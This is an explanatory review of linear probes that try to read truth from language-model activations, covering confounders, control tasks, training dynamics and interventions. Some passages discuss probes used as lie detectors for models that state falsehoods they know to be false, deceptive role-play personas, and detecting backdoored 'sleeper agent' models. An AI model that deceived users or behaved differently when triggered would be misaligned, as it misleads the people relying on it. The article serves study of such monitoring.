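# What linear probes of language model activations decode: truth, style, persona or genre

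## What does a linear probe read, and what could its score mean?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry, such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or whether a statement is true. Probes for truth have drawn much attention in work on language models, the networks trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots. A language model sometimes produces a falsehood because it lacks the information to answer correctly, and sometimes even though it answers the same question correctly in other circumstances. A probe that could detect the second kind of falsehood from the model's activations would work as a lie detector. Researchers have built many candidates, several of them very accurate on statements like those the probes were trained on, but they disagree about what these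 probes measure.

Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without changing what they measure. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error in classifying pictures fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

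### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

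Here h(ℓ) is the activation, the list of numbers the model has computed for one token after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's list separately. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so h(ℓ) is the token's original list plus the outputs of all layers up to ℓ. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

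An activation therefore holds far more than the identity of its token. At the full stop of "The city of Zagreb is in Japan.", attention has gathered information from the earlier words, so the activation there can carry something about the whole sentence. The same few thousand numbers can also carry the topic, the language, the tone, who is supposed to be speaking and what is likely to come next.

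Researchers probe activations at different tokens. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the full stop that ends a statement. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, use the token "Yes" or "No" while the model processes it as an answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. The model uses the final layer's activation at that position directly to choose its answer, so a probe on that activation can easily pick up the coming reply instead of the fact.

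### Fitting a probe and scoring it

To fit a truth probe, an experimenter runs labelled statements through the model and records one activation h for each, with the label y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. The commonest recipe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, and w · h is the weighted sum of those numbers. The function σ converts that sum into a probability. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The model's own weights stay fixed. The result is a direction, w, and the probe's score is how far an activation lies along it.

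A second recipe needs no optimisation at all. Take the average activation of the true statements, subtract the average of the false ones, and use the result as the direction:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark prefer this difference of means for a geometric reason. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the other feature. In the difference of means, the unrelated feature averages out, so θ still points along the truth direction. In their experiments, these probes generalized to new kinds of statement slightly better than logistic regression did. The argument requires the unrelated feature to vary independently of truth, and it often doesn't.

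The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay at 1 while all the scores drift upwards and a fixed alarm threshold stops working. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a shift of this sort, in which moving statements from raw text into a chat format changed a truth probe's offset but left its direction intact. A probe with an AUROC near 0 still separates true statements from false ones, because reversing the sign of its scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

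### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first codes truth, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The second codes style, with +2 for plain wording and −2 for the wording of a conspiracy theorist. The two style values are twice as far apart as the two truth values. Style plausibly also varies more than truth in real models, since wording affects every next token and truth affects few.

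An experimenter collects true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones from a conspiracy forum. All the true ones sit at (1, 2) and all the false ones at (−1, −2). The difference of means is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). On fresh statements from the same two sources this probe makes no mistakes. The other two combinations, which the training data never contained, come out backwards:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (2, 0) |
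|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | +10 | +2 |
| False, conspiratorial | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| False, plain | (−1, 2) | +6 | −2 |
| True, conspiratorial | (1, −2) | −6 | +2 |

The false plain statement gets 2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = +6, and the true conspiratorial one gets −6. So the probe has an AUROC of 1 on the first two rows, 0 on the last two, and 0.75 on an even mixture of all four. Logistic regression doesn't fix this, because it converges to the same direction on these two clusters.

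If the training set contains all four combinations of truth and style in equal numbers, the true statements average (1, 0), the false ones average (−1, 0), and the difference is (2, 0). The direction then has no style component, and the scores in the last column of the table depend only on truth. Partial balancing may not be enough for the difference of means. If three quarters of the statements keep the original pairing, the direction is (2, 2), and a false plain statement still scores +2 while a true conspiratorial one scores −2. Every true statement scores above every false one only when that share is below five in eight. Logistic regression does better here because it can separate true from false in all four groups using the first coordinate, and it moves towards doing so when the penalty is weak enough.

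Something similar happens in real models, with negation in place of style. Marks and Tegmark found that the true-minus-false direction for statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. They suggest that the model has a truth direction, say (1, 1), and a second direction, say (−1, 1), for a feature that correlates with truth in the plain statements and anti-correlates with it in the negated ones. The fitted direction is then the sum, (0, 2), for plain statements and the difference, (2, 0), for negated ones. These are perpendicular even though the truth direction is the same in both cases. The mix also changes with layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with roughly 0.1 for one that ignores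 negation. By the middle layers, the direction that ignores negation accounted for more.

### Six candidate meanings

A confounder is a property that goes along with the label in the training data, as style did above. Truth probes have several. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models the instruction "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The reply was that the government had faked it and filmed it on a Hollywood set. Because of the confounders, a high or low "true" score on that reply could mean several things.

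The score might track the truth itself, in which case it should be low. Even then, it may reflect one of several truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain truth directions ranging from very general ones to ones that work in a single domain.

The score might instead follow the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as the ordinary helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues test for this by sampling five answers to each question. But they discard the questions the assistant gets wrong, which are the only ones where fact and default belief differ, so their data cannot distinguish the two.

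Third, the score could reflect the view of the active persona, the character whose words the model is producing. In that case the score should be high, because the conspiracy theorist believes the landing was staged. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that truth probes assigned significantly different probabilities to the same controversial statements under a liberal and a conservative persona.

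A simpler possible explanation of a truth probe's score is that it reflects how likely the model finds the text. Models learn to give true answers, so they often find true text likely. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes generally did poorly at separating true statements from false ones, especially where the true statements were less likely. This is evidence that their truth probes detect more than likelihood, but it isn't evidence about other researchers' probes.

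A probe's score could also reflect compliance, meaning whether the answer is the one the instructions call for. When Lampinen and colleagues told a model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers, correct and incorrect answers switched sides along a direction that had separated them. They suspect that the direction had been tracking the behaviour the model treats as correct in context, which normally matches the facts.

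Finally, the score might reflect a text's style (how it is worded) or genre (what kind of text it is). *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that roles differ in style as well as in honesty, so a probe trained on honest and dishonest characters could detect either difference.

The table gives the score each reading predicts for four answers to the Moon question, assuming that the probe links "true" with sober, expository prose.

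| If the probe tracks | Assistant, true answer | Conspiracy theorist, own false answer | Conspiracy theorist, true answer in plain words | Assistant, false answer in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | high | low | high | low |
| Default belief | high | low | high | low |
| Persona's view | high | high | low | low |
| Likelihood | high | high | low | low |
| Compliance | high | high | low | low |
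| Style or genre | high | low | high | high |

In the third column, the experimenter has to prefill the answer in the model's turn because the character would not give it. Training data from the first two columns alone would not distinguish between fact, default belief and style. The rows for persona, likelihood and compliance match in every column, and only datasets designed to set truth against one of them at a time can separate them.

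In Jayabahu's game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained to detect one is identical to a probe trained to detect the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. In a model that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score for truth does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

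What a probe's score means depends heavily on the experimenter's choices. Across about 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt used during fitting explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the layer.

### Control tasks

An older worry is that a probe's accuracy may come mostly from its own capacity to learn rather than from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo and the task of naming each word's part of speech. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could solve the task only by memorising the tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

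A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and it could learn almost any labelling. This is a good part of the case for keeping probes linear. Hewitt and Liang accordingly compare probes to "craftspeople" rather than thermometers, because their results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

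Belinkov writes that the method suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. This matters for truth, which is a property of whole sentences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a later variant that shuffles entire sequences of labels between examples. On one task, the control probes had an accuracy between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes had an accuracy of at least 99.97%.

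High selectivity is weaker evidence for truth probes than Barez and colleagues suggest when they write that it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. In the two-dimensional example, no direction predicts shuffled labels, so the (2, 4) probe has excellent selectivity, but it still ranks plain falsehoods above conspiratorial truths. Random labels break the link with both truth and style, so a control task cannot show which of them the probe was using.

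### Decodable and used

Even if the experimenter balances the data and finds the direction (2, 0), which reads only truth, the model's next layer might take its input only from the second coordinate. Truth would then be decodable from the activation with an AUROC of 1, but it would have no effect on what the model writes.

A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov explains that this is because the model and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's score is computed without reference to the model's task. He describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still recover it. To learn whether a model relies on a direction, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the direction and checking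 whether the model's answers change.

If a probe is used only as an alarm, it may be enough that the behavior can be decoded from the activations. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A direction computed from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid's group attributed this to the large distance between triggered and ordinary activations, which many different directions would have separated. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the direction represented "danger".

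Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts that linear probes work well but objects to the inference that the directions they find are the network's own concepts. His evidence is a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. This shows that a model can respond to the same direction in quite different ways depending on how far along it an activation lies, which a probe's weighted sum would never reveal. However, Hewitt found the vector by optimising for this effect, so the result does not show that truth directions behave this way.

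## Why would a model trained to predict text represent truth at all?

If truth can be decoded from a language model's activations, representing it presumably helps the model predict text. Pre-training, the long first stage of training, does not label texts as true or false. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Predicting a common falsehood lowers the loss as much as predicting an equally common truth, so one might otherwise expect a model to repeat whatever claims appear most often in its training texts.

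The usual explanation starts from the fact that texts have authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by Jacob Andreas, describes a hypothetical encyclopedia in which each article has one author and different types of author believe different things. To predict how an article continues, a model has to infer from its opening which type of author wrote it. Real authors don't fall into such clear types, but their traits, values and habits of style also persist across documents, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that inferring these can make a speaker's text easier to predict.

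### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to truth in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They call a source of text an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. Neither is right about everything, but a model that has grouped them can predict that a similar source will be right about a topic, even if the model has never seen that source discuss it. The persona hypothesis is that models infer from the context whether a text comes from a truthful or an untruthful persona, represent this in their activations and continue the text accordingly. This can work only if truthful sources share recognisable features. Joshi and colleagues use "untruthful" to mean plausible misinformation in the training data, so the hypothesis doesn't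 cover errors that a model makes up itself.

Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe to predict, from Alpaca's activations on the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65% at layer 17. It was at chance on the instruction that preceded every question and rose as Alpaca processed more of the question. These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a probe that detects trick questions. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activation probably encodes the question's style or its false presuppositions, as in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?"

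In their other experiment on Alpaca, they trained the model further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts.

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
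| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (ordinary search questions) | 37.8% | 49.2% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so something more general must have changed. Ordinary question-answering practice did not produce the gain. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to give it more often. The separate set of 83 questions guards against this, and truthful training raised the score on it by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. The drop after untruthful training was much larger and carried over to this set. The evidence for a general untruthful mode is therefore stronger than for a truthful one.

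### Invented arithmetic

The persona hypothesis also makes a claim about training data. Joshi and colleagues tested it by training small four-layer models from scratch on equations. Each equation began with an agent's name, and each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. An agent that was truthful on an operator used its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent used it at most 20% of the time. In one corpus, agents A and B were truthful on every operator, and C and D were truthful on none. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

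Joshi and colleagues used a probe at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They fitted it on half the operators and tested it on the other half, and it did better when the corpus contained a truthful group. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the agent's name in that corpus is enough to predict truthfulness on every operator, so the probe only has to recognise four names. The model need not have grouped agents A and B together, because the labels used to fit the probe already group them.

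A further test of the model's own predictions is more convincing. Four new agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators. One, G, was truthful on all three, and another, D, on none. When the other agents in the corpus included a truthful pair, the model favoured the true answer for G on the fourth operator and the false answer for D. Without such a pair, it tended to favour the false answer for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the agent that G most resembled, which was truthful on two of G's three training operators but not on the fourth operator.

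The model seems to compute both the true and the false answer, and to select one based on the persona it infers. For the untruthful agent D, linear probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For agent G, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached between 24% and 48%. If larger models work this way, a probe could find the correct answer in the activations even when the model produces a false one.

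### Two facts and a hidden variable

Truthful sources tend to write in a certain style, so a model trained on ordinary text might learn only the style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) remove style and test whether a truth direction still appears. They assume only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

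Each training example in the toy model consists of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". A hidden variable T determines whether the example is truthful. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, T is 0 and both are drawn at random. A model can infer T only by comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorised for the first subject.

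Suppose ρ is 0.8 and a corrupted attribute is always one of 100 wrong ones. A model that has memorised all the facts but ignores T gives the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.002. A model that infers T gives the correct second attribute a probability of 1 if the first fact was correct, and each wrong one 0.01 if the first was corrupted. The table shows the loss on the second attribute in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

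| Example | Frequency | Loss if the model ignores T | Loss if it infers T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts correct | 0.8 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 | −ln 1 = 0 | 0.22 |
| Both corrupted | 0.2 | −ln 0.002 = 6.21 | −ln 0.01 = 4.61 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With K wrong attributes instead of 100, the average losses are

ignoring T: −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/K)

inferring T: (1 − ρ) ln K

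and the difference is

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of T, a measure of how uncertain T is before the model reads the first fact, and it doesn't depend on K. The saving is greatest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69 nats. At ρ = 0.99, the value in most of the experiments, it is only 0.056 nats. In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, a random replacement can happen to be the correct attribute, so the first fact doesn't reveal T perfectly and the saving approaches H(ρ) only as the list of attributes grows.

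The assumption that both facts are always true or false together is strong. As evidence that falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues use a corpus of news articles in which annotators marked whether each event had happened. The annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly not having happened, and they marked both of two events from the same article this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event marked this way need not involve a false claim, since an article may correctly report that a strike did not take place. The correlation is also weak. On those figures, knowing one event's label would reduce the average loss in predicting another's by only about 0.0002 nats, although a long document offers many chances to infer what kind of source it comes from.

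### How a comparison becomes a direction

In the simplest one-layer version of the model, the truth signal arises by cancellation. When the model reads "France", it adds a vector that represents the expected attribute, Paris. When it reads "Paris", it subtracts the same vector. If the text has "Rome" instead, the expected Paris and the subtracted Rome both remain, so the activation vector is longer after a false fact than after a true one.

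A linear probe cannot measure an activation's length directly, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate the two cases at this stage. But the model then divides each activation by its length, a step called layer normalization. Suppose the activation always contains a component of size 1 that marks the token's position, and that its squared length is 2 after a true fact and 3 after a false one. After the division, the position component is 1/√2 = 0.71 after a true fact and 1/√3 = 0.58 after a false one, so a probe can separate the two cases with a threshold. The same division raises the probability the model gives its top prediction for the second attribute when the first was correct, which lowers the loss.

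The direction appears late in training. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model with all its weights trainable memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point, it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. The linear encoding emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when the model began to lower its confidence after false facts. The encoding took longer to emerge at ρ = 0.999 and did not emerge at ρ = 1, where inferring T does not improve prediction. Small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) went through the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on pairs of factual sentences in English.

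Large pretrained models partly match the one-layer model. Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations at layer 11 along the true-minus-false direction tended to raise that probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 55% at training step 10,000 to 88% at the end, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the context was true rose from 0.67 to 0.83. However, the two phases, learning facts and encoding truth, overlapped, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization created the truth signal, which built up over many layers. Training may well give large models the same incentive to represent truth, but they probably don't do it with the one-layer circuit.

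Truth also becomes decodable slowly in OLMo-3, another model with public checkpoints. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds directions for personality traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training. This order would be expected if models first learn to recognise kinds of speaker and later use this to judge claims, but it doesn't show that one ability develops from the other.

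A model that distinguishes obvious truths from obvious falsehoods may be judging whether statements sound true rather than whether they are true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo-3 labelled examples such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" and then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pre-training went on, its answers repeatedly switched between following what is true and what sounds true. A probe fitted to obvious statements could likewise be detecting either one.

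### A judgement about the source

On both accounts, a truth direction may begin as a judgement about whether the text comes from a reliable source, which helps the model predict what comes next. Models do use such judgements. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama-2-7B on contradictory biographies of invented people, one version in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. The model favoured the newspaper version 64% of the time. When they added other biographies that agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the preference reversed. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked statements with random strings. One string always accompanied correct information, and another always accompanied incorrect information. In later training,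 the model learned new statements more readily when they carried the reliable string.

Arguably, the direction does not represent truth. For the arithmetic corpus with two truthful and two untruthful agents, Joshi and colleagues built the true and false meanings of each operator from the same formula with different random constants. Swapping the labels would leave the same kind of corpus, so the model can learn at most that there are two groups of agents. The toy model has a similar weakness. If its corrupted attributes followed a consistent rule, such as always naming the capital of a neighbouring country, a model that had learned both sets of answers would still save H(ρ) by inferring T. But T would then only indicate which set the text drew on, and at ρ = 0.5 nothing in the data would show which set was true.

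Experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) support this objection. Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability it divided between that solution and all the possible errors, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed a single consistent rule, the figure was 48.8%, and models of other sizes showed no preference for the truth either. One exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, for which the figure was 55.6%. Training seems to favour consistent answers, which usually include the true ones but can also include systematic errors.

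The opposite answer is that the origin of a representation doesn't determine what it represents. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model has no style to go on, so it can judge whether a source is reliable only by checking the source's claims. If the subject stays the same and the attribute changes from correct to incorrect, the score changes. People also learn whom to trust partly by checking claims against what they already know, and this doesn't make their idea of truth an idea about speakers.

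The second answer seems right about the toy model, but in natural text a model can recognise a reliable source either by its formal wording or by the accuracy of its claims. The probe's score responds to the facts only if the model uses accuracy. What a probe can detect also depends on where in the text it is applied. The Alpaca probe was applied to the question, before there was any answer to check, so it could at best predict whether the answer would be truthful. A probe at the end of a statement can pick up the result of comparing the statement with what the model has memorised. Even then, the model is comparing the statement with whatever its training data most consistently supports. For well-known facts this nearly always matches the truth, so high accuracy on ordinary factual datasets would not show which of the two a probe tracks.

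## What is the evidence that truth probes track truth?

A probe that separates true from false statements about cities could be using any difference between the two groups. The evidence that it tracks truth therefore comes from testing it on new topics and sentence forms, where accidental differences should disappear, and from interventions that move an activation along the probe's direction. The best-known evidence of this kind is still Marks and Tegmark's work on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

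### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models would almost certainly understand, so they built each dataset from one simple template. One set has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", another gives the meanings of Spanish words, and a third compares two numbers written out in words. They made negated versions of the first two by adding "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They also borrowed three messier collections of claims for testing.

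In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted to number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy with all three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. The number and Spanish statements share almost no vocabulary or subject matter. Probes transferred less well in the 7B model, where the number statements grouped by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

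Likelihood could also explain the transfer to Spanish. The log probability that the 70B model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95 for the Spanish statements and 0.85 for the city statements. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. A probe for likelihood should therefore rank the false negated statements above the true ones, and Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text scored below chance on datasets of this kind. But when they added negated city statements to a truth probe's training data, its accuracy improved mainly on the negated Spanish statements. That improvement is better evidence that the probe tracks truth than the 95% figure.

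### Making false statements count as true

To find out which activations affect whether the model labels a statement true, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first. Three groups of activations shifted the answer towards "TRUE". One lay over the city's name and another over the last token of the prompt, where the model is already forming its answer. The third lay over the end of the statement and its full stop, where they fitted their probes. The statements used to fit the probes came with no request for a verdict, so the direction the probes found is unlikely to represent only the coming word "TRUE".

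They then added the probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would give the average false training statement the same probe score as the average true one. They measured success using P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. Suppose this averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the figure for false ones to 0.42. The effect is then (0.42 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

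| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
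| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 70B model, a direction computed from number comparisons reversed most judgements about Spanish vocabulary. This is hard to explain unless the model uses a shared representation to judge both. In the 13B model, directions found by difference of means had much larger effects than those found by logistic regression, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction.

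The fifth row is awkward because a direction from non-factual text had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements in both models, even though it classifies truth poorly in general. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set. But they tested all their interventions on that set, so the interventions, unlike the negated statements, cannot separate truth from likelihood. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

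*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses an intervention that doesn't rely on a "TRUE" label. It moves the activation of a premise along a truth direction and measures whether a hypothesis that follows the premise moves in the same direction. The results suggest that a premise affects the model's assessment of a conclusion partly through this direction. However, the probes' scores also often changed in response to context that should have made no difference to a statement's truth.

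### The problem with "not"

A few months before Marks and Tegmark's paper appeared, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes failed on simple negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and trained them on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes classified unseen scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer, but scored only 37% to 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were responding to it, but not nearly enough.

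When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere.

### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

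activation = m + τg + τsp

Here m is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and p is a polarity-sensitive direction that flips with negation. Bürger and colleagues estimate both vectors by least squares.

If m is zero, g is (1, 0) and p is (0, 1), then a difference-of-means probe fitted only to affirmative statements has the direction g + p, or (1, 1).

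| Statement | Activation | Score along g | Score along p | Score along g + p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Bhopal is in France (false) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bhopal is not in France (true) | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The affirmative probe classifies the first two rows correctly but fails on the last two. The score along p is positive whenever the sentence mentions India, whether or not it contains "not". So p may represent only whether the two names belong together, which is close to the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had proposed.

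How badly the affirmative probe fails depends on the lengths of the two vectors. A true negated statement has the activation g − p, and its score along g + p is

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If p is longer than g, this is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the lengths are equal, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if g is longer, it ranks them correctly. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even when a general truth direction exists, because its training data never separated g from p.

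Bürger and colleagues estimated g and p on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction, g, classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while p was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. g also worked for statements joined with "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

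*Truth is Universal* builds a lie detector from the two directions and tests it on conversations in which the model itself had produced a falsehood after some preliminary context. In a summary of the paper, Bürger reports 95% accuracy for the detector and 79% for logistic regression. When a reader asked whether g was an elementary feature or a mixture of several features, Bürger replied that they could not rule out a mixture. This matters because a mixture could stop tracking truth on some kind of text that nobody has tested.

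Language models may represent truth and falsehood along directions that are not exact opposites, in which case a low "true" score is not quite the same as a high "false" score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was above −1, the value for exact opposites, especially for the probe that generalized best.

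### Layers and model size

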